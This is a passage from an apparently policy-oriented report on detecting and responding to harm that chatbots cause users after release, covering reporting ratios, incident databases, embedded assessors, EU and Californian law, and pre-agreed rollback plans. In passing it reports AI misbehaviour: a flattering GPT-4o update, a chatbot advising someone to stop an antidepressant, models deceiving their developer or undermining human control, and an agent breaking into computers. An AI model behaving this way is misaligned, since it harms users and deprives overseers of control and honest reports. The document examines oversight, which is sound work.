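
The *proportional reporting ratio* is 3% ÷ 1% = 3. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people used each version. The ratio also stays the same if only one affected user in fifty reports a problem, as long as that rate holds for both versions and every kind of problem.

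Those conditions often fail. A newspaper story about chatbots and medicines could triple the share without any extra harm. If the new version caused more of every kind of harm, the shares would stay the same, and so would the ratio. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the damage.

Such reports would still be needed alongside automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services, and software should detect such faults more easily than a user's worsening depression.

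### Public incident databases

Public databases already collect reports of AI harm, mostly from the news. Two of the largest are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which searches news stories around the world. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. The two could therefore give different totals for the same year.

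News coverage also determines which incidents these databases record. Mengesha and colleagues warn that they over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or widespread harm. A chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier might never be recorded. The databases are better for finding new kinds of harm than for measuring how common each kind is.

Social media has a similar bias. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update partly because examples of the flattery were funny and easy to share, so likes and reposts showed how many people had the same complaint. Accounts of chatbot-related delusions appeared on Reddit at about the same time, but they were long individual stories and drew no comparable response. Delusions are also harder to fix than a bad update, so the format of the complaints may have mattered less than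 Dai and colleagues suppose.

### Embedded assessors

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access inside an AI company as its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR and sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

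METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers can therefore compare METR's opinion with Anthropic's but can check only part of METR's reasoning.

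In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it used its freedom to disagree by adding that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review is a direct check on a developer's self-assessment, although it concerns the automation of AI research and not the welfare of users.

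OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the *alignment* of its models, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

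| | Access | Publication | Are user outcomes in the stated scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Not mentioned; the first report was about how much AI speeds up research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work | No; it studies whether models undermine human control |
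| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions | No; it studies the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for those two groups. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

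Transluce says that OpenAI's programme does not provide employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

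Whether a developer should have the right to delay publication also depends on the type of harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but harder to justify when assessors find that some users are getting worse, because those users could protect themselves if they knew.

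Embedded assessors could study user outcomes if companies widened the assessors' remit. They could start by checking OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. To do this, they would review a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and publish the classifier's error rates. They could also hold the sealed forecasts in a contest between developers and outsiders. But they would still need data from users to learn what happened after a conversation.

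### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to report severe incidents, not to measure how users fare. The table lists the main duties in the European Union (EU), California and New York.

| Rule | Who it covers | Data it requires | Incidents it requires companies to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Performance throughout the system's use | None |
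| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the general-purpose AI code | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Monitoring after release (under the code) | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | None on users' outcomes | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
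| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models | None on users' outcomes | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | None |

Article 72 and the code come closest to requiring outcome monitoring. Mengesha and colleagues note that both require companies to collect and analyse relevant data, but neither specifies how. A company could measure whether people were better or worse off, or count error messages. The code is also voluntary, although it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act.

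"High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so Article 72 does not cover an ordinary chatbot. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025.

Serious incidents under the EU Act include deaths, serious harm to someone's health and violations of fundamental rights, but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues report that companies have ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them, so a pattern across several countries could go unnoticed.

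The threshold in California is much higher. SB 53 covers catastrophes, deaths or injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It would not cover one user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a rise in loneliness among millions of people. An earlier version of New York's law covered only incidents involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the state has since adopted California's definition.

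SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, deals with harm to individuals. As signed in October 2025, it requires operators to publish their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts and to report how often they refer users to crisis services. The number of referrals doesn't show what happened to users afterwards, and it could rise either because more users are in danger or because the chatbot refers people more readily.

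Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe its purpose as producing evidence for later laws, and report that it has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the New York law for relying on how much computing power a developer used for training, because an AI agent built on a smaller model can also do damage. Matias and Zhang want companies that deploy models to report incidents too, since the developer of a model that anyone can download and run may never learn of an incident.

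### Does anyone comply with the monitoring rules?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, appear to show that most companies don't do the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 out of 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. A program searched the reports for words associated with each legal duty and found no evidence of Article 72 monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents.

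This figure doesn't show how many companies broke the law. The high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 at the earliest, so almost all the incidents happened before Article 72 bound anyone. The researchers also applied Article 72 to incidents around the world. And a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest may have no reason to mention how the supplier monitored its software.

The study's most striking result has a different problem. The researchers classed 87.5% of the incidents detected by companies' own monitoring (about 21 of 24) as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those detected by outsiders such as journalists and users (about 24 of 456).

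But the program used the way an incident came to light as one sign of compliance. If a company's monitoring had found the problem, that counted as evidence that the company had monitoring, so the comparison is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues do mention two other reasons for caution: companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and problems that companies find and fix quietly may never reach the database.

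The contrast was smaller under an American voluntary framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%. Evidence of monitoring counts towards that score too, so this result isn't independent confirmation. A fairer test would be to inspect companies' monitoring before anything went wrong, then compare how quickly they found later problems.

The study is more useful on what happens once harm becomes public. In 57.5% of the incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after outside pressure. Companies can evidently withdraw a product, but it is difficult to get them to do so before the harm attracts press attention.

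### Dividing up the work

No existing arrangement both measures outcomes independently and obliges the developer to respond. The last row of the table describes one that could.

| Arrangement | Who collects the data | Who sees individual records | Who publishes | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own monitoring | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it chooses | Nobody, unless a law applies |
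| Public incident database | Volunteers and software, mainly from news | Anyone | The database | Nobody |
| Embedded assessor | Mostly the developer | Assessor, within limits | Assessor, after redactions | Nobody, unless the contract says so |
| Serious-incident law | Developer | Regulator | Often nobody | Developer reports; regulator may investigate |
| Independent outcome panel | University or public body | University or public body | University or public body | Developer, by a deadline |

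The independent panel holds the users' questionnaires, which the developer never sees. The developer and the regulator receive each alarm at the same time, so the developer does not decide whether to report it. The developer keeps control of the model because only the developer can investigate the cause quickly and restore an older version.

The panel would not replace the other arrangements, because it would be too slow to respond to an agent that is breaking into another company's computers and too small to detect a very rare harm. Public reports could alert it to problems its questionnaires did not cover.

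### Objections to outside assessment

Earlier critics of embedded assessors worried that the assessors would grow too close to the staff. METR has been unusually open about a related pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which any company could leave without public notice. METR stands by its conclusions, but it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

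An assessor that refuses payment from developers, as Transluce has done, avoids one source of pressure but still needs their permission to access the data. A legal right to the data would do more, because an assessor that can't lose access has less reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could also choose the assessor and pay it from a fund that all large developers pay into.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for outsiders than for developers. Detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in loneliness takes about 12,600 people, split into two groups. Paying each of them $100, as OpenAI and MIT did in their four-week trial, would cost $1.26 million before salaries. That is a small sum for a company with a billion users, but charities rarely have it to spend every time a model changes. Dai and colleagues note that many outside auditing projects rely on foundations and end when the money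 runs out. A compulsory levy on developers would be a more reliable source of funding.

Assessment might also examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

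Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, suggest a broader method in which assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and examine both how the organisation built the system and what results it produced. They tried the method on a company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found problems specific to each system, but two trials can't show that anyone ended up better off.

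Finally, companies may ignore what assessors find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gathered 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of advanced AI models. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a larger set of 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

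Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of inaction is probably below 86%. But nobody outside those companies could check whether the fix worked. The obvious remedy is to require companies to reply publicly by a deadline, either describing the fix or explaining why none is necessary. For an outcome alarm, the reply should follow rules that everyone accepted before the alarm went off.

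### Agreeing on the response beforehand

An alarm changes nothing unless someone acts on it, as the trials in which therapists ignored their feedback showed. The developer will also find it hard to decide calmly, because it has just launched a new version, competitors are about to launch theirs, and there is nearly always an innocent explanation for the figures.

A simple calculation shows how much room there is for argument. Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, L the harm from keeping a dangerous version in use, and C the cost of withdrawing a safe one. Withdrawing the version is the better choice when:

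p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the developer should withdraw the version once the chance that the alarm is correct exceeds 10%. If L and C are equal, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50%. A company that doesn't want to withdraw a popular model can therefore justify keeping it by raising its estimate of C. It has much less reason to do this if it must agree on both figures with outsiders months earlier, before anyone knows which version will cause problems.

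The calculation also shows why waiting for proof can be a mistake. In the therapy questionnaire example, only about a quarter of alarms were correct. With L at nine times C, that would be more than enough to justify restoring the previous version while the investigation continued.

A response plan for a consumer chatbot might look like this. The deadlines are illustrative.

| What has happened | Response | Deadline | Who is responsible |
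|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration among users of a new version passes the first limit | Check for data errors and changes in who uses it | 3 days | Panel and developer |
| The rise is still there after those checks | Stop giving the version to more users, interview some of those affected and inform the regulator | 7 days | Developer |
| Deterioration passes a second, higher limit | Restore the previous version unless an outside committee agrees to an exception | 1 day | Developer |
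| The investigation ends, whatever it finds | Publish the evidence and the decision | 30 days | Panel |

Investigation comes first because many alarms have a harmless cause. But without a deadline, it can become a way to avoid acting, as when the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust kept attributing its high death rates to problems with its records. The threshold for the automatic response should be high enough that false alarms rarely trigger it, because a needless rollback may bring back faults that the new version had fixed.

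Mumtaz and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what would cause a company to withdraw a system, and who would be accountable. OpenAI can already halt a research model quickly, but for gradual harm to users, the lack of a rule about when to halt a system is a bigger problem than speed.

Restoring an older version does not help people whom the newer one has already harmed. Someone who stopped taking an antidepressant on a chatbot's advice may still be off it after the rollback. The developer should therefore notify the people who used the faulty version, explain the problem and tell them where to get help. It should test the wording of the notice first, because telling some therapy patients that they were progressing poorly may have made them worse.

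The panel should keep sending questionnaires after the response to an alarm, to find out whether it worked. If deterioration falls among people who had the withdrawn version and stays level among everyone else, that is also some evidence that the version caused the deterioration.
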